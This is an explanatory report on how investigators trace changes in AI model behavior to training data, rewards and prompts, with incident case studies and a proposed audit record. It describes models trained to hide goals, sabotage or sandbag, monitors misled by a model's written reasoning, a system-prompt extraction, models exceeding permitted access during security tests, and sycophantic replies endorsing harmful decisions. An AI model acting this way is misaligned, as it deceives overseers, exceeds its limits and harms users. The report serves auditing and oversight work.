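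Paulo and colleagues also found that filtering a model's data helped less when the scores came from a different model. A developer therefore can't rely on scores from a cheaper model, or from last year's version, to explain the current one. Because each score concerns a single example, the method also tends to miss effects that depend on a group of examples, which is the same problem as with changes 3 and 11.

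Different attribution methods can give different answers from the same records. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several and report the one that supports their claim. A company that wanted to blame a supplier's data for its chatbot's behavior would have a reason to do this. An auditor can guard against it by choosing the method before seeing any scores and asking for the results of every method the company tried.

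### Matching text to training data

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that does this for OLMo, whose developers have released all of the models' training data. The data for the largest model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool is fast because it uses a prebuilt index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The software can therefore look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For each answer, it finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the data, keeps the longest and most unusual of these, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes 4.46 seconds on a server without graphics processors,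 although the index needs a lot of fast storage (the server has 40 terabytes).

When OLMo wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the original web page. In another case, it found a step from a solution to a competition math problem word for word in the fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues also had a language model rate the relevance of the results from 0 to 3. The first document shown averaged 1.82 and the first five averaged 1.50, so many of the matches had only a loose connection to the answer.

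Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. Many documents may contain the sentence about the Space Needle, and deleting only the one displayed would almost certainly change nothing. The model might also have assembled the same words from separate facts. Showing that a document mattered would require removing it and any others that say the same thing, then retraining the model.

The lack of a match doesn't rule out the training data as the source either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked on very short snippets but did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke up the match. More importantly, the behaviors that worry investigators most may share no words with their source. In subliminal learning, for example,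 the training data may contain only numbers.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for patterns instead of exact words. They began with odd behavior in current chatbots. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers suspected that models learn to associate the form of a question with a type of answer, such as contradicting the user, because fine-tuning data comes in separate batches, each with its own style.

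They could test this on Tülu 3, an open model with public fine-tuning data. Their tool, TURF, compares the features of a prompt the model handled badly with features of the training examples, and proposes an explanation of the form "when the model sees this, it does that". They often found a simple explanation, such as a correlation in one data set that nobody had noticed. Such a correlation is only a possible cause, so they also ran experiments in which they removed data. They could document odd behavior in Claude and the other commercial models but not trace it, because the fine-tuning data is private.

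Text tracing and pattern searches need the full text of the training data, divided by stage and data set. The European summary of training content gives general descriptions and size bands, so it would be no use for either. But a developer could run OLMoTrace on its own data and answer an investigator's questions without publishing it.

### Comparing a model's internals before and after

When the training data is missing or the developer won't share it, an investigator who has the weights from before and after a fine-tune can still learn something by comparing the two versions of the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent information the model has extracted from the text so far. If fine-tuning has changed the model, the two versions will produce different activations for the same words.

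Minder and colleagues describe a simple version of this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They fed 10,000 ordinary texts to the original model and the fine-tuned one, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They translated this average into words, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the translated words included "stocks" and "investments". For the model that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, they included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".

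In a test on 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent used the method's results to try to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The signal was strong because all the examples in each data set had the same subject. It mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Developers of commercial models usually train on many kinds of data at once, so the method would probably work much less well on their updates than on a customer's small fine-tune. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) supports this concern. It compared seven methods of training the same harmless quirks into models. One quirk was mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military.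 The training method strongly affected how easily other tools could detect a quirk.

Other comparison methods look for internal features that one model has and the other lacks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that such a method could have flagged the flattery in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o before release, because testers don't need to know in advance what they are looking for. The paper did not test this, since outsiders don't have GPT-4o's weights. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are too insensitive to pick up subtle changes from fine-tuning.

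An auditor with a single concern may need only a narrower measurement. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports a score, calculated from the change between checkpoints, that rises with the strength of harmful fine-tuning. Rankings by this score hardly changed when the researchers varied the learning rate and the length of training. An auditor could use a high score to flag a fine-tune for closer review, but not to identify the examples responsible.

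### Checking data before training

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025, which can be used to look for problems before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or malice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can find the direction automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The general method is to have the model answer questions both with and without the trait, then subtract the average activations without it from the average with it.

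A developer can then score each training example against the vector **v**:

score = **v** · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

A high score means the example would push the model toward the trait. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because an example that resembles what the model already writes won't teach it much. A faster version, called the vector filter, skips this subtraction so that the model doesn't have to write an answer to every prompt. Kowal and colleagues showed mathematically that both scores roughly approximate an influence function in which the trait replaces a test example.

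They also measured the speed of each method on 1,000 examples. The right-hand column extends their figures to a million examples on the same equipment.

| Method | 1,000 examples | A million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 13 days |
| Persona vector, with the model's own answer | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 16 hours |

The time for influence functions doesn't include calculating the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

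To test the fast scores, Kowal and colleagues built data sets that were half harmful, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. The persona vector scores worked better than ordinary influence functions on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions. They did much worse, and sometimes failed completely, on math problems with wrong solutions, which also make a model more malicious but do not look malicious. The fast methods are therefore weakest on data whose harm is hard to see, which human reviewers are also most likely to let through.

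Results on real data were more promising. Fine-tuning a base model on a public collection of conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training only on the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. Both evil scores are low, so the safety gain is modest, but a developer could get it with very little computing.

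Tests can cover only the traits that someone has thought to describe, however much compute is available. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) puts a thorough test of one trait at about 13 GPU-hours, so checking 50 traits would take about 650 GPU-hours for every new version. The researchers propose a screen that needs about a thirtieth as many generated answers.

A forecast can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an attempt to predict, from a model's weights before fine-tuning, how far its responses to particular prompts would move toward misalignment. For insecure code, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was roughly 0.8. But predictions made for harmful data worked nearly as well for the harmless, educational version of the same data, and vice versa. The predictions mostly reflected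 how easily the model's responses to each prompt change, and were of little use for judging whether the data was dangerous.

### Blind audits of models with hidden goals

All these tests give the investigator a behavior to explain, but in practice somebody first has to notice it. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this step in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a goal based on reward hacking, then trained it further to conceal that goal. Four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

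This result is impressive, but it is hard to tell how much any one tool contributed, because there were four teams of differing skill. The same people can't repeat the exercise with different tools, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, describes a way around this. The company gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary. The agents could chat with the model, examine its activations and search its training data by meaning.

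A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fix on an early idea and stop looking, so Anthropic ran many at once and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Examining the model's internals and searching the training data were the key tools. This is the best available evidence that access to training data helps an auditor find a hidden goal. However, Anthropic developed the agents on the same model it tested them on, so success rates may be lower in other cases.

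The search helped partly because Marks and colleagues had included documents describing the behavior in the training data, where an auditor who searched for the right idea could find and read them. A harmful goal that arose by accident during reinforcement learning would have no such documents. The closest equivalent would be logs of what the model did to earn its rewards.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the test to 56 models. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or inventing citations. They trained some models on documents about the behavior and others on conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to teach the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

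With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It gave the model the beginnings of many different texts, without the usual chat format, and collected what the model wrote next. Tools for examining activations helped on some models but did worse overall. How the models were trained affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

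None of these tools searched the training data, so AuditBench cannot show how much that would have helped, but one result suggests it would have. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. It almost always escaped detection in ordinary chat. When the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data contained many such users. The agent then found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. An auditor with access to the data could have counted the mentions of Anthropic directly.

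Failed audits can be more informative than successful ones about the access auditors need. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors could only send prompts to the models and read the answers. This access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Audits do better on easier targets. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit would catch models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of two harmless models.

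An auditor succeeds in these games by describing the behavior correctly. They can do that without finding which data or reward produced it, so the cause is often still unknown after a successful audit.

### Records each method needs

| Method | Records it cannot do without | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Testing saved checkpoints | Checkpoints from during training, and a fixed set of test questions | When the behavior appeared |
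| Retraining without a suspect | A full list of changes, the starting checkpoint, all data, reward code and settings | Whether the suspect caused the behavior |
| Influence functions | The trained weights, every training example and the objective | Which examples probably contributed |
| Text tracing | The full text of the training data, by stage | Where the same words appear |
| Comparing internals | Weights from before and after training | The likely subject of the training |
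| Persona vectors | The starting checkpoint, the new data and a named trait | Which examples may strengthen that trait |
| Blind audits | Access to the model, preferably with its weights and data | What the hidden behavior is |

An investigator would normally start with the methods that need the least compute and save retraining for the few possible causes that remain. The starting checkpoint and the exact training data are the hardest records to do without. If a developer has deleted the data, comparing weights may still reveal what the data was about, but nobody can retrain without part of it to see what changes. If the starting checkpoint is gone, an investigator can still search the data and rank the examples, but cannot repeat the fine-tune to check the ranking.

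## Incidents in which changed behavior was investigated

When an AI product misbehaves in public, its developer sometimes publishes a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and how staff found out. In the published cases, developers could usually confirm the cause if it lay in instructions or software, but mostly gave only a likely explanation if it lay in training.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter users

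OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is plausible, since users may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal. It had also seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases,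 but had no evidence that memory generally does so.

OpenAI was more definite about the release decision, which it later called wrong. The model had done well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, discourages flattery. OpenAI went with the favorable results and released the model.

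The trial was a poor check on this change. If people like being flattered, a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter them, and it will then do well in a test that measures their approval.

By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI still had the old model, so it could begin the rollback on Monday before it understood the cause.

Outsiders had much less evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, and had compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback. This comparison can show which instructions changed. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency remedy, so a difference could be part of that remedy rather than a cause of the problem. Outsiders could not compare the reward signals in the same way.

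OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for flattery, let some volunteers try updates early, and explain each update's known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that it had written too little about the changes in its release notes. In medical device terms, the rollback was only a correction, while the new tests were a step toward preventing a recurrence.

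### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In 2025, xAI traced three abrupt changes in Grok's behavior to its instructions. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's public system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it (Fortune, 2025).

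On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed Grok's prompt again. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast's account asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI called the change unauthorized and reversed it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company admitting that the change bypassed its code review.

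xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing prompts without a review, and a monitoring team working around the clock. It did not explain how the person had obtained such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out. Since xAI could say when the change happened, it presumably had a log, and such logs normally show whose account made a change. The company did not publish a name.

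At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code behind Grok on X and accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI noticed on the morning of July 8, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI then looked for the cause by experiment. Its explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces, describes several ablations that pointed to three instructions. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to go along with hateful posts in the same thread. The company removed the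 old code, reorganized the system and published the new prompt.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, checked this explanation against xAI's published history of system prompts and found that the line about political correctness was missing. He blamed xAI's practice of updating the public copy by hand and suggested automating the updates. Anyone relying on the public history would have ruled out an instruction that xAI identified as a cause.

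On July 12, Musk put more emphasis on the underlying model. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the model, as Maginative reported. Both explanations could be right, because removing three lines from the prompt can stop the behavior even if a differently trained model would have stayed civil with them. Running the old prompt on another checkpoint would test this, but xAI did not report doing so. Outsiders could not investigate the model's role either because, as The Decoder noted, xAI had disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods.

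### Serving faults that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. Some speculated that Anthropic was limiting the quality of its output or had quietly changed its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic instead found three faults in the systems that run the models, which McAllister (2025), in Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes:

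- **Routing:** From August 5, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made it much more common. In the worst hour of August 31, it affected 16%.
- **Corrupted output:** On August 25, a misconfiguration on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips, made Claude occasionally choose words or characters that it should almost never use. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
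- **Word selection:** When Claude picks its next word, the software considers only the most probable candidates. A shortcut for finding them sometimes left out the best one. Engineers had unknowingly hidden this bug with a workaround in December 2024, and exposed it in late August 2025 when they removed the workaround.

A list of recent changes could have misled engineers investigating the word-selection bug. It would have included the removal of the workaround, but the faulty code was older. Restoring the workaround would only have hidden the bug again.

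The pattern of complaints was also confusing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their later messages tended to go there too. One programmer could therefore get poor responses for a week while a colleague using the same model noticed no problem.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them to the traffic change, because the company had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes.

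Anthropic began fixing the faults on September 2 and finished on September 18. As a precaution, it reversed the word-selection change for Sonnet 4 too, although engineers could not reproduce the bug there. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the first two bugs it resolved.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the systems that customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that programmer Mike Hearn criticized the company for planning more evaluations when ordinary software tests seemed to be missing. He noted that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its output.

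Tests also failed to catch the problems in spring 2026, when three product changes made Claude Code seem less capable. Anthropic said the caching bug had passed several human and automated code reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug when engineers gave it all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and has built tools that make these changes easier to audit. Fortune (2026) reported that some users still distrusted the explanation and said the company had "gaslit" them by denying the problem for weeks.

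### The reward that favored goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was fairly harmless, but this is the best-documented case of a developer tracing an odd habit to a particular reward.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the cause only after mentions rose much further with GPT-5.4.

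The first clue came from sorting ChatGPT's responses by personality, a setting that users could choose. One option, Nerdy, had a system prompt with instructions to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so they were about 78 times as common per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt could have explained some of this, but the habit was growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected training. Staff used Codex, the company's programming agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the data sets they examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with creature words higher.

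OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared in ordinary conversations. It tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy setting. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

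OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex to reduce such mentions.

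The investigation depended on the reward scores, the answers that received them, and the fine-tuning data. With only the final weights and a general statement of the training objective, OpenAI might have concluded that the Nerdy prompt fully explained the changed behavior, when it explained only part of it.

The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. It also did not explain why a reward for being nerdy came to favor goblins.

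### Problems caught during training

Developers can sometimes trace a behavior to its cause before a model's public release. In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning when staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Some training tasks did mention a reviewer, and the model had apparently carried the habit over from them. It was also adding many disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty.

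Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff responded by discarding three days of training, returning to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changing the training environments and resuming. If they had kept only the latest checkpoint, they would have had to train the habits away or start much further back.

Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Staff traced the mistake to several misconfigurations in the training software. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities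 to cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs.

This is close to how device makers practice change control. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

### Anthropic's search for causes in training

Anthropic found it harder to explain four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The company reported three of the incidents on July 30, 2026, and found the fourth in August.

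Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed between its July report and its September assessment. The July report treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward continuing with the task, and that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

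A model's written reasoning could mislead one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. Investigators should keep a model's written reasoning in the incident record, but check it against what the model did.

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. A classifier flagged milder examples in 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. If the rewards had directly reinforced the behavior, the rate would probably have risen.

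The most informative evidence came from a choice between two versions of Mythos 5. The first included a few early environments meant to teach the model to respect limits. For example, one might make a task impossible and reward the model for accepting failure instead of looking for a workaround. Staff had weak evidence that these environments made the model lazier, so they left them out of the second version. They also changed the rewards to penalize unnecessary questions.

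The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the environments was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behavior.

To test this, researchers took a checkpoint from midway through the released model's reinforcement learning and trained a new branch from it with a broader set of these environments. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the new branch 2.8.

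This experiment is closer to an ablation than any described in the other post-mortems about training. It is good evidence that more training of this kind reduces biased reasoning. It does not show that the environments Anthropic left out would have prevented the incident, because the new branch used a broader set of environments. The two original versions also differed in how they rewarded questions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the environments. Anthropic reports only one trained model for each branch, so chance may explain some of the difference.

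Anthropic's decision to release Mythos 5 resembles OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o. Both companies had a weak warning that behavior had worsened and a clear sign that people liked the new version. Anthropic's warning was easy to discount because the result was within normal variation, but such a result can also mean the test is too imprecise to detect a real decline. Under a non-inferiority test like those in some FDA change plans, an unclear result would have counted against the new version.

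### How far the cases answer the four questions

The table compares the main cases on the four questions an investigation has to answer.

| Case | Version | Changes | Cause | Approval and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The April 25 update | Some of the combined changes | Probably the combination, including a new reward | OpenAI relied on good test and trial results over testers' unease; no names |
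| Grok, May 2025 | Prompt changed on May 14 | An instruction on a political topic | The instruction | Change bypassed review; no name |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code updated on July 7 | Old instructions returned | Three lines, found by ablation; the model's own role is unclear | Not stated |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Affected models and dates | Three serving faults | Found, though engineers could not reproduce one fault on Sonnet 4 | Not stated |
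| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Affected models and dates | Three product changes | Found by debugging, ablation and user feedback | Internal tests and reviews had found no serious problem; no names |
| Goblins, 2025–2026 | Successive GPT-5 models | A reward for the Nerdy style, then reuse of the model's answers | Strong evidence, but no retraining without the reward | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Named model | Fewer alignment environments and a new penalty | No single cause; fewer alignment environments probably contributed | Anthropic relied on usability and a small, uncertain decline in tests; no names |

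The developers could usually say which version misbehaved and when, but none named the person who approved a release. They may well know who did, and there are fair reasons not to expose an employee to public anger. An auditor would still need the name to check whether the approver saw the warning signs.

Seven cases are also too few to show how often developers can trace harmful behavior, and the developers chose which cases to publish. Users had already noticed most of these problems, so the companies had to respond, and the goblin case was amusing enough to write about. Companies have much less reason to publish a failed investigation, or one into harmful behavior that nobody outside the company had noticed. The published cases therefore probably make tracing look easier than it is.

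Outsiders could not check the internal records behind any of the explanations. Willison found that xAI's account did not match the prompts the company had published. Anthropic's July account turned out to be incomplete, and the company corrected it only after its own staff did more work.

Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the four security incidents independently. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's description of that access does not specifically mention training data or reward code, which METR would need to check the company's conclusions about training.

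## Designing an equivalent record for general-purpose models

No law requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep a file as detailed as a medical device maker's, but researchers have proposed most of the parts such a file would need.

The parts fit together better as a running log than as a snapshot like a model card. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a dated list of events in which nobody may change an old entry. Each entry includes identifiers for the model, data set and deployment involved, so an investigator can find every recorded event for one model between two dates.

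Software can write most of the entries. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that developers can attach to a widely used training program with a few lines of code. The library records when a fine-tune started, the learning rate, the random seed, each saved checkpoint and each test score. People write the decision entries, which can be approvals, waivers or attestations. A waiver lets someone depart from a normal safeguard for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that a license allows training on a data set. Each decision entry names the person responsible, gives their reasons and points to supporting documents.

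The audit trail proposal covers rewards only briefly. Reward reports, which Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, cover them in more detail. In a reward report, the designers of a reinforcement learning system explain what they want it to optimize, why they chose that measure and how it could go wrong, and they update the report when they change the system. When the system is a language model, a second model often scores its answers by following written grading instructions. Replacing the second model can change which answers score well even if the instructions stay the same, so an investigator needs a copy of that model as well as the designers' explanation.

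The table combines both proposals with details that turned out to matter in experiments and incidents.

| Part of the record | What the developer keeps | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source, license, filters, version and hash of each data set. For generated text, the checkpoint that wrote it and its instructions | List the data behind each version, and find every model that may have inherited a fault |
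| Objectives | Reward code, reward models, grader instructions and relative weights, with the training steps each applied to. Known ways to cheat | Work out what training actually rewarded |
| Fine-tuning runs | Parent checkpoint, complete examples, settings, seed and saved checkpoints. Discarded runs and the reasons for discarding them | Find when a behavior appeared, and repeat the run with one thing changed |
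| Evaluations | Test questions, scoring rules, thresholds fixed beforehand and every result, including repeats | Compare versions on the same test |
| Approvals and dissent | Who approved the release and which files they received. Waivers, objections and replies | Establish who knew what before release |
| Deployment | Checkpoint hash, system prompt, filters, routing and settings, with times and the share of users | Identify what produced a particular answer |

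The audit trail needs an entry type for objections, which it currently lacks. The best warning about the flattering version of GPT-4o came from testers who felt that something was slightly off, and a list of approvals would have left out their concern.

Most of this needs little storage, but checkpoints are large. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes to run. To resume its training exactly, a developer usually needs a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for each weight, about 840 gigabytes in total. A developer could save this full set at the start of each training stage and save only the weights at checkpoints in between.

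### Tracing a harmful release

A hypothetical company's assistant has run on version 7 since May. On September 1, the company starts releasing version 8, which it trained with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On October 13, a woman reports that the assistant praised her brother for stopping his bipolar medication. He is now in the hospital. She sends a copy of the September 20 conversation.

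On that date, half of all users still had version 7. According to the deployment log, the brother's account was in the other half. The log also contains the checkpoint's hash, the system prompt and the filters. The investigator calculates the hash of the stored checkpoint, and it matches the one in the log.

The entries for the two versions list three changes. The company gave the ratings reward 15% of the total weight, added 40,000 fine-tuning conversations, and inserted a line in the system prompt asking for a warmer tone. The reward settings also show an unlisted change. The company scaled down all the other rewards to make room for the new one, so the safety reward fell from 30% of the total to 25.5%. An engineer had written under "known ways to cheat" on August 12 that the ratings reward favored answers that agreed with the user, even when the user was wrong.

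To look for the cause, the investigator gives both versions the conversation up to the message in which the man says he has stopped taking his pills, and collects 200 replies from each. Version 7 praises the decision in 6 replies (3%) and version 8 in 120 (60%). With the old system prompt, version 8 still praises it in 57% of replies, so the prompt made little difference. In checkpoints from the training run, the rate was 4% after fine-tuning on the new conversations and rose during reinforcement learning.

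The investigator then repeats the reinforcement learning from its starting checkpoint, three times with each of three sets of rewards.

| Rewards | Replies praising the decision, in three runs |
|---|---|
| Ratings reward included, safety at 25.5% (as in version 8) | 54%, 58%, 63% |
| No ratings reward, safety at 30% | 2%, 4%, 5% |
| Ratings reward included, safety at 30% | 49%, 52%, 57% |

Without the runs in the bottom row, the investigator could not tell whether the new ratings reward or the weaker safety reward caused the damage. Those runs show that the ratings reward caused most of it. Three runs of each kind are few, but the rates are so far apart that chance is an unlikely explanation.

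The 200 replies also help estimate how likely it is that the update caused the reply in this case. Version 8 praised the decision 60% of the time, and version 7 would have done so about 3% of the time, so the update accounts for roughly 95% of version 8's harmful replies to this message. Whether the reply put the man in the hospital is a medical question and can't be determined from a training record.

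The head of product approved the release on August 28. Her approval entry lists one attachment, a summary stating that users preferred version 8 in 56% of comparisons and that it had passed every safety test. None of the tests covered users who announce dangerous decisions. Two of the six expert testers had written on August 24 that the model agreed with them too readily, but their comments were not attached. The company therefore had a warning that the approver may not have received. The investigator has to ask her whether she heard about it some other way. Ojewale and colleagues expect investigators to interview staff even when they have a complete audit trail.

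### Whether a change plan could carry over

A record like this helps after someone has been harmed, while a predetermined change control plan is meant to stop a bad version before release. Plans for medical devices rely on a bounded intended use, measurable acceptance criteria, a small number of planned changes and a regulator who can refuse approval. General-purpose models lack all four to some degree.

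A general-purpose assistant has no intended use narrow enough to limit a plan, so a developer could instead limit the kinds of update. The plan might allow new data from listed sources and changes of up to two percentage points in the weight of an existing reward, and require a separate review for everything else. Version 8 would have needed that review because its reward was new. But even a narrow update can have broad effects, so the developer would have to test widely after permitted updates too.

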